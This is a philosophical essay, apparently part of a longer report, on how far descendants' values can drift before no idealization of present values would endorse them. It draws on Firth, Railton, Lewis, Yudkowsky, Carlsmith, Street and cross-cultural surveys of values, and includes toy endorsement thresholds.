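# How far descendants' values can change before no idealization of present values endorses them

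## What does it mean for present values, once idealized, to endorse a future?

People today disagree with their great-great-grandparents about slavery, marriage, animals and God, and their own descendants will probably disagree with them. Value drift is change, from any cause, in what a lineage of agents ultimately cares about. The lineage may come to include uploads, which are minds that run on a computer after a detailed scan of a human brain, and artificial minds that people design from scratch. Their values could differ from present ones much more than any human generation's values have differed from the previous generation's. Moral philosophers therefore ask how far values can change before present people, thinking as well as they could, would no longer approve of the result.

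Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes a mild case. Most people today do not want as many children as possible. They want sex, and many want to raise a few children, but with contraception those desires no longer lead to the largest possible families. Bostrom argues that if technology and social organization froze in their present state, selection would probably realign people's desires with reproduction, perhaps by giving them a direct desire for reproductive success or a strong instinctive aversion to birth control. This could happen without anyone arguing for the new values or choosing them.

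Many people now would dislike that outcome, but it is unclear how much their dislike should count. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what a very powerful AI should aim at, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) points out how recently black Americans rode in the back of the bus, and wonders whether people today will also come to look like barbarians. He suggests that later generations may regard keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school as crimes. A slave-owning society of 1750 with a veto over its descendants' values would have vetoed abolition. If people today had the same veto and relied on their unexamined opinions, they could block an improvement that nobody has thought of yet.

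People's unexamined opinions of a future can also be too favorable. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines Alfred, who wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. Doggo is actually a simple robot without consciousness, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. Someone who looks forward to a galaxy of cheerful machine descendants may likewise be wrong to assume that they are conscious. A fair test of the future therefore needs a corrected version of present values. Philosophers call this correction idealization. It adds information, consistency and reflection to what a person or group already cares about.

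On the view that Carlsmith calls idealizing subjectivism, a thing is intrinsically valuable relative to an agent if and only if, *and because*, the agent would have certain attitudes towards it after idealization. A moral realist, who thinks that value exists whatever anyone feels, can also care what an informed and reflective person would approve, but as evidence of value rather than its source. The question about descendants therefore makes sense on both views.

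### Four versions of idealization

The American philosopher Roderick Firth gave the best-known modern statement of one version in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his analysis, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. According to the reference entry on the theory at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, this observer knows every non-moral fact, is "omnipercipient" (roughly, able to picture all of those facts vividly), is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. The observer's knowledge is limited to non-moral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew what is right. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement*, a 2022 article in the journal *Dialogue*, classes the theory as dispositional, because moral truth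 depends on how someone would react, and absolutist, because the answer does not change with the speaker.

Firth's ideal observer is free of ignorance, weak imagination, favouritism, temper and contradiction, but is otherwise "normal". Being disinterested, the observer presumably cannot condemn a future merely because strangers inherit it. But its verdict on descendants depends heavily on whose psychology counts as normal. An observer with a normal human psychology keeps ordinary human feelings about company, play and affection. One with the normal psychology of some later species might know the same facts about the same world and react differently.

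Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) replaces the impartial observer with a personal adviser. The adviser, A+, is an actual person, A, given unlimited powers of thought and imagination, faultless means-end reasoning, and full knowledge of himself, his circumstances and the laws of nature. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's condition. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton defines A's good by what A+ would want A to want, and not by what A+ wants for himself, because the two can differ. A+ has no desire for more information, since he already has all of it, but he may well want the ignorant A to seek some.

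Railton's procedure corrects A's ignorance and bad reasoning but leaves his constitution alone. Railton accepts that some people may be so made that things others find repulsive are good for them. He would sooner call a cruel desire immoral than deny that satisfying it could ever be part of anyone's good. He also holds that a thing is good for A at a given time only if the facts that ground the interest exist at that time, and he sets aside the question of how interests evolve, which includes value drift. A+ could advise on behalf of A as he now is, or on behalf of a descendant as she will be, and the two pieces of advice may conflict. Asking whether *present* values endorse a future means asking for the advice given on behalf of A as he now is. It also extends Railton's account a little, from what is good for A to what A+ would want A to want for the world after him.

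In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis makes the judge a group. His schematic definition counts a thing as a value exactly when it belongs to the right category and we are so disposed that we would value it if conditions were ideal. This leaves open what valuing is, which category of things is meant, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily. Lewis answers that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that the ideal conditions are those of the fullest imaginative acquaintance with it. Two of Carlsmith's other characters show what these answers correct. Denny knows that $10,000 to a malaria charity would probably save several lives but still leans towards buying a grand piano; if he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give the money. Harriet feels a sadistic wish for her co-worker to fail and wishes she did not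 feel it, so by Lewis's standard she desires the failure but does not value it.

Lewis holds "us" fixed, which makes his question about who "we" are the most important of the five for descendants. He concedes that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that other things would have been values had our dispositions been different. If "we" includes everyone in the lineage, even people a million years from now, then whatever they would value under ideal conditions has as good a claim as what present people value, and a change in values can hardly be a mistake. The question of whether present values endorse a future is therefore only substantive if "we" means people alive now.

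Yudkowsky's proposal is the most ambitious, since it idealizes all of living humanity at once and changes people more than the others do. Coherent extrapolated volition is what humankind would wish if its members knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. In one of his examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one good sense Fred wants box B. A harder case is Fred's decision to kill Steve. Fred believes that Steve is a danger to others, but the history of Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and has rationalized his decision. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

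This scheme fixes its starting point, the minds of the people who exist when the process begins, but almost nothing else. It has no list of principles, and the procedure may even rewrite itself if people would want it to. Yudkowsky worries about how far the result may end up from those minds, and he distinguishes three distances. At short distance, people would readily agree with their extrapolated wish once someone explained it. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument to agree. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. An idealized judge of our descendants may therefore be nearly as strange to us as the descendants are.

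### Values, lives and worlds

The claim that idealized present values would endorse a future could mean that they endorse the descendants' values, the lives the descendants lead, or the world they make. Idealized values could easily endorse one of these without endorsing the others.

Bostrom notes that uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so an upload population might double in days or less. No economy grows that fast, so without limits on copying, average income would fall to near subsistence. Every copy could hold exactly the values of a thoughtful person today, and an idealized judge might approve of all their values but be appalled by their lives. The reverse may be true in the birth-control example, where the judge may see the people's attitude to contraception as a narrowing of what humans care about, even though their lives, in large and affectionate families, go well.

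A future can also contain things we value without its inhabitants valuing them as we do. Bostrom is sceptical of the hope that play and art might survive in a competitive future because they are hard-to-fake signals of fitness, like a peacock's tail. But if they did survive this way, and descendants danced and wrote poems only to advertise their quality, a judge who cares about what the world contains might be content, while one who wanted the descendants to love poetry for its own sake would be less so.

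It is most natural to endorse or reject a future as a whole, including its inhabitants' values and lives. The idealized present values determine how much each of these counts. The descendants' values will usually count heavily, even if the idealized values give them no importance in themselves, because whoever controls the future goes on shaping it. The descendants' approval of their own world tells us little about whether idealized present values would endorse it, since almost any agent with stable goals approves of a world that serves those goals.

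### How good is good enough

Approval also comes in degrees, so the test needs a threshold. Write V_i(f) for the value that a future f has according to an idealization i, and B_i for the value, on that same idealization, of the best future that humanity could actually reach from here. Then i endorses f when

V_i(f) ≥ t × B_i

where t, the endorsement threshold, is a number above 0 and no greater than 1.

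The formula compares ratios, which are arbitrary without a fixed zero point, and the natural choice is to give extinction with nothing afterwards a value of 0. For example, a future worth 30 against a best of 100 scores 0.3, but if we add 100 points to everything, the same future scores 130 out of 200, or 0.65. Futures worse than extinction have negative value and fail at every threshold. The best attainable value must also be finite, and idealized values must be precise enough to yield numbers. Yudkowsky, for one, would not take that precision for granted. Where people's extrapolated wishes scatter too widely to predict, he wants the process to leave options open. The test does not require a common scale between idealizations, because it measures each future only against the best future according to the same idealization.

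If t is just above 0, nearly any future better than extinction passes, including one with a small, poor, mildly contented civilization. That threshold seems too lax for most purposes, since a future could count as a success while lacking almost everything that could have made it good.

When t is near 1, the test becomes extremely harsh, for reasons that have little to do with strange values. Suppose that, under some idealization, a future's value is proportional to the number of good lives in it, and that the best attainable future fills a billion planets. A flourishing Earth that lasts just as long but never expands scores one billionth. It would fail at t = 0.9 and also at t = 0.001, although its inhabitants might share all our values. So a low score does not by itself prove that values have drifted. A high threshold also doesn't require values to stay the same, because the best future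 according to idealized values may well include moral growth. Reasonable people will set t differently, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano has a separate numerical test for AI successors, which is discussed elsewhere in this report.

### All, some or none

Different idealizations, such as Firth's observer and Railton's adviser, may give different results for the same person. The same idealization may also give different results for different people. Andy Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's, which need an account of what counts as a value if people turn out not to share the relevant disposition. There may be more than one answer even for a single person. Railton allows that A+ could find several sets of wants equally appealing. His suggestion for making A+'s wants definite depends on the order in which a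 person learns things making no difference in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'".

The score of a future f on each reasonable idealization i is V_i(f) divided by B_i. If its lowest score is at least t, all the idealizations endorse it. If its highest score is at least t, at least one does. Descendants' values have changed too far for any idealization of present values to endorse the future once its highest score drops below t.

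This standard is generous. A future can lie inside the edge even if most idealizations condemn it, so the edge would be a poor guide for choosing which future to build. Yudkowsky was more cautious in the rules he first sketched for his AI. He wanted it to be slower to act on a distant "yes" than to heed a distant "no". If far-off future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons no one can now follow, that is a reason not to destroy cheesecakes but only a weak reason to make more. He demoted these rules to optional features before he finished the essay. The outer edge is still useful for identifying the futures that nobody's idealized values could defend.

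The toy table below uses invented scores. Under the first idealization, a wide range of conscious goods matter, such as love, humour, art and friendship. Under another, only pleasure matters, and under the last, only discovery by conscious minds. The varied descendants are mostly uploads, with rich lives and some tastes that nobody has today. The two bleakest futures come from Bostrom. In one, conscious workers do nothing but repetitive drudgery. In the other, uploads have outsourced their mental functions one by one until only an economy of unconscious modules remains.

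| Future (toy scores) | Wide range of goods | Pleasure only | Discovery only | t = 0.01 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied descendants | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | all | all | none |
| Universe of simple pleasure | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 | some | some | some |
| All work and no fun | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 | all | none | none |
| Unconscious modules | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | none | none |

At the lowest threshold, even the drudges pass under all three idealizations. More surprisingly, when t rises to 0.95 (right-hand column), the varied descendants fail although they score well under all three, while the universe of simple pleasure still passes because no future could score higher under one of them. Under the "some" standard, a stricter threshold therefore favours futures that score extremely well under one idealization over futures that score fairly well under all of them.

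The unconscious modules fail throughout only because of which idealizations are included. If we add one that values complexity whether or not anyone experiences it, and it gives the modules 0.6, they pass at both 0.01 and 0.5. Adding idealizations can move the outer edge outwards but never inwards. Its position therefore depends on which idealizations count as reasonable, and a critic may suspect that, with enough freedom in the procedure, some idealization would permit anything.

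## Could some idealization endorse anything at all?

This suspicion is easy to prove. Let f be any future that humanity could reach, such as a galaxy full of paperclips, and let i be a procedure that turns a person into someone who cares only about how closely the world resembles f. For that person no attainable future beats f, so V_i(f) equals B_i, the score is 1, and f passes at every threshold, even t = 1. If every way of changing people counts as idealizing them, the same argument works for every future except extinction, which always scores 0. Our descendants' values could then never change too far, which is the triviality objection.

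Nobody would call most such procedures idealizations. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith mentions blows to the head, brainwashing and neural rewiring as ways to make a person want only to cause suffering, eat bricks or produce helium. The objection has force only if there is no principled way to tell these treatments from a good education. An obvious proposal is that proper idealization only gives people more information and makes them more coherent.

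### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula whose only basic aim is to maximize the suffering of others. More information would not reform him, because he already knows how much his victims suffer, and imagining it more vividly would only increase his enjoyment. Gibbard was replying to Christine Korsgaard, who argues that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing humanity, so a consistent Caligula is impossible. If she is right, requiring coherence is enough to stop an idealization from endorsing many possible futures. Gibbard doubted her argument, as do most philosophers in this debate who think values depend on what people care about.

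Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) collects several such characters and calls them "ideally coherent eccentrics". Its title refers to Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pleasure and pain in the ordinary way except when they will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post critical of Street, explains her analysis of the case. If the man's preferences flip at midnight, he will spend Tuesday regretting the painful operation he arranged on Monday, and his earlier selves will have to plot against his Tuesday self. To be fully coherent, he would have to stay indifferent through Tuesday itself, even while in agony on the operating table.

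Street thinks that once we describe the eccentrics this fully, they look less like people making a mistake and more like creatures of another kind, and our ordinary intuitions are a poor guide to such creatures. She accepts that Caligula, as described, has reason to torture people, though the rest of us have plenty of reasons of our own to stop him.

The eccentrics show that a well-informed and coherent mind could want anything. But the triviality objection also requires that people who exist now could reach any ends at all by becoming informed and coherent. Caligula had his ends from the beginning, so his case doesn't show that someone with different ends would come to share them by becoming informed and coherent. To show that an idealization of present values would endorse his kind of world, the objector has to describe a route from someone's actual values to his, in which each step improves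 that person's knowledge or reasoning.

### Can anyone be fully informed?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that full information is unworkable as a standard for how well a person's life goes. His argument starts from the premise that someone judging several possible lives must know what each is like from the inside, and can learn some of this only by living them. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post that outlines the paper, distinguishes a serial version of this judge from an amnesiac one.

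The serial judge lives the lives one after another. Suppose one is the life of a villager who has never left his valley. If the judge starts it remembering forty cities, she is no longer living the villager's life. The amnesiac judge forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all her memories at the end. She then has the villager's opinion of his life and a banker's opinion of hers, each formed by its own standards, but no way to tell which standards to use. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations idealization removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

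Connie Rosati (1995) describes full-information accounts as an attempt to lift people out of their limited perspectives into an unlimited "bird's-eye perspective". She argues that someone who gained that perspective might end up with different motives, and it is unclear why their new wishes should have authority over the person they were before. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, says she thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about.

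Both objections are more serious when the lives in question belong to descendants. A person today can partly imagine being a villager, but probably can't imagine being an upload that splits into a thousand copies and merges again days later. The adviser also has to know more than present science. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, argues that restricting the relevant information to the science of the subject's day would make a person's good depend implausibly on when they live.

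Defenders of full information reply that the critics ask for too much. The forum outline points out that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never errs, which no ethical system could supply. A commenter there says he can judge a day spent with a good book to be better than a day spent being beaten up by angry baboons. Another suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, we should call the two lives incomparable, much as we accept that some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Beaulieu's 1997 master's thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be are already part of her motives, so a full-information account need not ignore them.

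These replies seem good enough for coarse comparisons, but they don't yield a single verdict for each person. They allow many idealized versions of Sobel instead of one, so the triviality objection returns as a question about how much those versions can disagree.

### Why correct people's values at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what justifies some theorists in idealizing. We charge a watch's battery because we want the watch to show the right time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would be no defect, because any reading would be correct. A moral realist can treat reflection like charging the battery, as something that helps people track what is really valuable. But if people's attitudes create value, there is nothing for better attitudes to track, and it is unclear why the attitudes of an informed and calm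 person should count for more than those of an ignorant and angry one.

The challenge bears on the triviality objection. A realist can say that brainwashing is bad idealization because it leads people away from the truth about value, but a subjectivist can't give that reason. Despite his doubts about full information, Sobel defended idealizing against Enoch. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that theorists who ground moral facts in our responses rarely count all of our actual responses, but privilege some. Dorsey thinks both sides have misunderstood the issue. In his view, the core of subjectivism requires us to idealize people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

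A subjectivist has an easy answer for Alfred and his robot puppy, Doggo, since learning the truth about Doggo serves an aim Alfred already had. But Carlsmith counts this as basically the only one of his eight examples of error that fits the pattern. Harriet, for instance, has a sadistic wish and also wishes to be rid of it. If we delete the sadistic wish for that reason, we favor one of her wishes over the other, and no fact about the world requires that choice.

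Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing among tiny mirrored machines. He calls this "kind of like happiness", but when Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, he says the closest short answer is no. He also says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree after the same enhancement. He can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become, in effect, a paperclip maximizer with a human past.

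Carlsmith looks for something that would settle which idealized self has authority. The facts alone don't settle it, because they don't determine how much weight to give simple principles against particular intuitions, or in which order to read the books that might change his mind. His present opinions about how to reflect might settle it, but they conflict with one another, and relying on them would put them beyond criticism. Asking which procedure his idealized self would choose is circular, and it excludes almost nothing, because a competent brainwasher can make victims grateful for the brainwashing. Adding more checking doesn't help either, because if ten copies of him thinking for a thousand years could have made a mistake, then perhaps a hundred copies thinking for a billion years could correct it, and there is no natural place to stop.

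Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are candidate advisers, and that a person still has to choose which of them to trust. In another essay, he suspects that an inquiry is too unconstrained if its endpoint *defines* the truth, as if it could veer towards "maximize bricks!" and make that the right answer just by continuing.

### Which procedures should count?

Even if no procedure is uniquely correct, we could exclude bad ones. Three conditions look promising: the procedure must start from values that someone actually holds, it must correct errors rather than add new goals, and that person must find it acceptable before undergoing it.

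We can test them on Nora, an imaginary school secretary. She loves her two sons, choral singing and treating people fairly, and she mildly likes good stationery. She reflects for a century and ends up wanting only paperclips. Someone might have drugged her in year forty. She might have read a book like one that Carlsmith imagines, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly converts its readers to egoism, except that Nora's book makes them want only paperclips. Or she might have argued herself into it, dropping values for the sake of simplicity until one was left.

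One possible condition is that an idealization must start from values that someone holds. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes an idea behind it, that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. The condition excludes Caligula, because he is imaginary and his approval is no evidence of what present values would endorse. It doesn't exclude Nora's case, because she is a real person in the story and all three histories begin with her values. Even if we also require every final value to descend from an initial one, her fondness for stationery could be that initial value.

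The condition also creates a problem for the generous standard, on which one endorsement is enough. If even one of the roughly eight billion people alive truly cared about nothing but paperclips, a galaxy full of paperclips would meet that standard without any reflection. To avoid this, we would have to start from values that many people share.

An idealization could be limited to correcting errors, without adding new ends. We would then ask which false belief, bad inference or contradiction each change in Nora's values repaired. The drug repaired none, so that history fails. The history with the book probably fails too, unless the book taught Nora something that bears on what she already cared about.

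In the argued history, Nora may claim that she was removing conflicts, but choir practice and her sons only compete for her evenings, which is not a contradiction. A person can consistently value a dozen things and trade them off, so coherence never required her to cut her values down to one.

Genuine contradictions also leave some freedom, but it is limited. Carlsmith's Giovanni believes that he may not let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that he may buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases do not differ in any way that matters. He has to drop one of these beliefs, and coherence doesn't determine which. If Nora had ten independent puzzles of this kind, and solved each by dropping one belief out of three, she could end up in any of 3^10 = 59,049 consistent positions, each of which keeps two thirds of the beliefs involved. Repairs like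 this could change her values a lot, but they could not leave her valuing only paperclips.

To get that far, she also had to assume that a simpler set of values is better. We can't dismiss this assumption as silly, since it also helps persuade some philosophers that only pleasure matters. Those philosophers and their opponents disagree about whether having many values is an error.

Applied strictly, the condition would also exclude changes that most people welcome. Someone who learns to love opera has not corrected a mistake, and a civilization that allowed only corrections might never acquire a new ideal. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard 2018) presents a dilemma about acquiring new values. If my new values are continuous with my old ones, I am not really changing myself, and if they are discontinuous, it is hard to see how I could have made the change myself.

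**Acceptance at the start.** If we show the young Nora the paperclip galaxy and ask whether she accepts it, she is horrified, and all three histories fail. But under this rule, the slave-owners of 1750 would also get their veto over abolition. If we instead describe only the procedure, a century of reading and thought with all the facts available, she might happily agree. The book and the argument are then both allowed.

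Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, offers an intermediate rule while interpreting Railton. What my informed self can reasonably want me to want is limited by what it could reliably convey to me, and can't rest on changes of desire that it could not publicly justify. The older Nora would have to give the younger Nora reasons for preferring paperclips to her sons, and "You would see it if you had read the book" doesn't count as one. Galaxy Joe fails this test too, since he admits that he can't explain the appeal of his mirrors. If he is right about them, rejecting his values may be a real loss, but present people could not know what they were losing.

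Shemmer's rule, combined with the ban on inserting ends, excludes the drug, the book and almost every version of the argument. The exception is a version in which the young Nora hears the case for simplicity, follows each step, and agrees at the end that paperclips were what she cared about most. In that case, it seems that she was an unusual woman from the start and that her values really did lead to paperclips.

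### What limit is left?

A realist will find all this needlessly complicated, because paperclips are not valuable and Nora is wrong however coherent she has become. On this view, an idealization is admissible if it tends to bring people closer to the moral truth, just as Enoch's watch needs a battery because a working watch is more likely to show the right time. If the truth settles how good each future is, the admissible idealizations that reach it will agree, so it doesn't matter whether we require the approval of all of them or only one. There is then a definite limit to how far values can change and still be endorsed, and reflection cannot move it.

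But we have no fully independent way to check whether a way of reflecting is reliable. We judge it partly by whether its conclusions look sane to us now, which uses our present values as evidence. Galaxy Joe might also be right that puppies are nearly worthless and mirrors precious. Loeb notes that accounts that separate a person's good from her motives face a problem of alienation, since it becomes unclear why she should care about it. A limit on value change that no improved version of anyone alive would recognize has the same problem. It might be the right limit for what is good, but it would not come from present values.

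For the anti-realist, the limit comes from our actual starting points. Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, defends a version of what Street calls Humean constructivism, on which what a person has reason to do depends on what that person already values. Maclure argues that its defenders must also clarify the part that shared history and social practices play in constituting morality. If they do play a part, the starting point includes not only one person's desires but also practices such as promising, mourning and raising children, which a lone paperclip collector can't redefine.

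This gives a limit that clearly excludes values very far from ours but is vague about nearer ones. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealized selves would try to maximize helium or eat as many bricks as they could. He says that torturing cats would be a mistake for him, because none of his remotely plausible idealized selves favour it, however much they disagree about other things. The same reasoning applies to humanity as a whole. If evolution had made us a species of Caligulas, the limit would lie elsewhere, but that is no objection to using it here, because the question is about the values people actually have.

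Carlsmith goes further than most anti-realists. When a friend was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out to be a Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow it, even if every procedure converged on the same villain, because what he would become under certain conditions is only one more fact to respond to. This makes the limit partly a matter of decision, but it need not support the triviality objection. If a procedure has no authority over people until they grant it, then a procedure that ends in paperclips has none over someone who sees where it leads and declines to follow it.

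## Which human values are core and which are peripheral?

If the limit on value change comes from what people already care about, it matters which of those things a future could acceptably lack. People care about their children, justice, football, table manners and the survival of minority languages. A value is core if no idealization of present values would endorse a future that had lost it, and peripheral if its change or loss would not by itself rule out endorsement.

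In principle, we could test each value directly. To test friendship, we would take the best attainable future in which nobody cares about friendship and ask whether it still scores at least t under idealized present values. Nobody knows what that future looks like, so in practice we have to rely on indirect signs that a value is core.

The answer also depends on how many idealizations have to approve of descendants' values. If one is enough, a value is core only when every reasonable idealization treats it as core. Friendship and justice are then peripheral if a pleasure-only idealization is reasonable. If a discovery-only idealization is reasonable too, pleasure is also peripheral, and consciousness may be the only candidate left. If every reasonable idealization has to approve, the list of core values grows quickly, because one idealization that can't do without friendship makes friendship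 core. Most people care about many goods, and the indirect signs are most useful for working out what idealized versions of them could not give up.

### Ends and means

Much apparent value drift is probably descendants replacing a means with a better one, which loses nothing their ancestors ultimately cared about. A farmer in 1400 who heard that his descendants had given up oxen might fear that they were starving. He would stop worrying once he heard about tractors, because he valued oxen as a means and the harvest, or the family it fed, as an end.

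Things that began as means can become ends. Farmers grow fond of their oxen, and people still sail although engines are faster and bake bread they could buy. So the farmer's descendants did lose something, though few of us would call their world a failure because of it.

Being an end is therefore not enough to make a value core. Nora, the school secretary, likes good stationery for its own sake, but a civilization that didn't care about it would be fine. A core value may not even have to be an end, because some means have no substitute. Suppose that peace matters only because war ruins lives. Descendants who had planet-destroying weapons and did not care about peace might soon wipe themselves out, so their indifference to peace could be enough to prevent any idealization of our values from endorsing their future.

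### Values that recur across cultures

A value held by people with different religions, economies and climates is unlikely to be a local accident, and an idealization of almost anyone alive would start from it. Recurrence across societies is therefore an attractive sign that a value is core, and it is also the easiest sign to measure.

*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared survey answers from 63 nations. Respondents rated 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi grouped 45 of these values into ten types. They had representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations or regions within them, and checked the results against about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 college students in 54.

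Benevolence, which includes helpfulness, honesty and loyalty, ranked first on average in all three sets of samples. Self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) followed closely. Power always ranked last, with tradition and stimulation just above it. The rankings were similar almost everywhere, and 83% of the samples correlated at 0.80 or more with the average. The main exceptions were the black African samples and the students from Fiji and the Philippines, who put conformity first and rated self-direction unusually low.

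These numbers measure what people say guides their lives, which is different from what a good future requires. Pleasure and enjoyment, which the survey calls hedonism, ranked seventh in the representative samples, below achievement. But a future in which nobody enjoyed anything would strike most people as a disaster, while a future without much ambition might not.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used anthropologists' descriptions instead of questionnaires. They hold that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, so they expected people everywhere to approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. They searched an archive of ethnographies for passages about ethics in a stratified random sample of 60 societies and found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of them coded every paragraph, and a third coder who did not know the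 hypothesis coded the 1,426 that looked relevant. The coders agreed only moderately at first (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) and settled their disagreements by discussion.

Of 962 observations, 961 were positive. The exception was an ethnographer's report that the Chuuk of Micronesia admired open stealing because it showed dominance. Seven other paragraphs on the Chuuk recorded approval of respect for property. For each behaviour, the table gives the number of societies in which the coders found approval of it, and describes an invented future in which the underlying problem would hardly arise.

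| Behaviour | Societies out of 60 | Future that might not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 (90%) | Nothing is scarce |
| Helping kin | 47 (78%) | Designed minds have no relatives |
| Helping one's group | 44 (73%) | One mind makes up the whole civilization |
| Reciprocating | 43 (72%) | Nobody is able to break a promise |
| Respecting superiors | 35 (58%) | Nobody has a rank |
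| Being brave | 32 (53%) | Nobody can injure anyone else |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 (15%) | Anyone can copy any good for free |

The result is impressive, but a little less so than 961 out of 962 sounds. The coders treated the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which made positive observations easy to find. They recorded whether a society approved of a behaviour, not how strongly. Curry and colleagues had the impression that the societies ranked the values differently, with family above group in some and below it in others. The figure for division is low partly because the coders counted only sharing that settled or prevented a dispute, not general praise of sharing. *Gods are watching and so what?*, an article about belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, also warns that databases of coded ethnographies tend to have systematic gaps and unrepresentative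 samples.

*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry 2024) extended the analysis to 196 more societies by having a computer count words associated with each of the seven values. It again found most of the values in most societies. Counting words is cruder than reading paragraphs, but the added societies make it less likely that the result came from an unrepresentative sample of 60.

A value held by every human society would not necessarily be core, because a shared value can come from shared circumstances. Schwartz and Bardi explain their ranking by what societies need to function: first cooperation within close groups, then productive work, then some satisfaction of people's own desires. They suggest that the African samples differ because the respondents grew up in households averaging more than ten people, where hierarchy and crowding reward conformity. If household size can change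 which values people put first, copying, redesigned bodies or an end to scarcity might change them much more. For questions about descendants, all the human societies ever studied are something like a sample of one, because they share a recent ancestry, a kind of body and a need to eat.

Universal values are also not always admirable. Curry and colleagues count revenge as a form of reciprocity, and they cite earlier surveys in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed it and 90 of 168 societies accepted vengeance by kin groups as legitimate. If descendants lost all interest in revenge, many people would call that progress. Some values that were once rare seem to matter more. Organized opposition to slavery was rare before the eighteenth century, but a future whose inhabitants saw nothing wrong with slavery would horrify most people today.

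A value that depends on circumstances may still be core. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Where trade and money were more common, stories gave more prominence to trust and to universalist moral values, and he offers tentative evidence that markets caused part of the difference. But even if trade taught people to care about strangers, that would not show that something else could replace this concern, just as needing schools to teach mathematics does not show that we could do without mathematics.

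### Values that survive reflection

Endorsement depends on what people would value after their mistakes were corrected, and recurrence is only evidence of what they value before that. Some widespread values might disappear once people knew more, as Alfred's concern for Doggo would. For example, if people want revenge because they believe it will ease their pain, evidence that it doesn't might weaken the desire. Kindness to children doesn't seem to depend on a mistake like this.

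This criterion excludes values that rest on errors, but it counts too many others as core. Someone who has learned every fact about coffee and tea may still prefer coffee. That preference survives reflection because it contains no error to correct, yet nobody would call it a core value.

The criterion can also exclude too much, because reflection leads people to different conclusions. In a comment on Curry and colleagues, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentions utilitarian friends who argue that kinship has no special moral weight, and communities of anarchists who would reject deference to superiors. Presumably his friends reached their view through reflection. Requiring a value to survive everyone's reflection would therefore exclude love of one's own family from the core, while requiring it to survive only someone's would admit nearly everything. A compromise is to require that a value survive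 most people's reflection. Meeting that standard gives a value a good claim to count for something, but it doesn't tell us whether a future without that value would be acceptable.

### Could I imagine wanting this?

In an online discussion of which artificial minds would make good successors, one participant suggested a different test, which is whether you could imagine wanting what the successor wants if only inessential facts about you were different. A successor could pass this test without sharing your actual preferences.

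The test works well for matters of taste. Suppose descendants with better hearing write music too high-pitched for anyone today to hear. I can easily imagine loving that music if I had their ears, and the range of my hearing doesn't seem essential to who I am. So replacing Bach with ultrasonic music would be a peripheral change. But to imagine wanting a galaxy of paperclips, I would have to remove nearly everything I care about.

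The test depends on which facts about me are essential, and the participant did not claim to know which are. Let E be the set of these facts. A value w passes if there could be a version of me who shares every fact in E and wants w. If E is empty, every value passes, including the love of paperclips. If E contains all my current wants, only those wants pass. Adding facts to E can never let more values pass, so someone who dislikes a future can always exclude it by adding the right fact.

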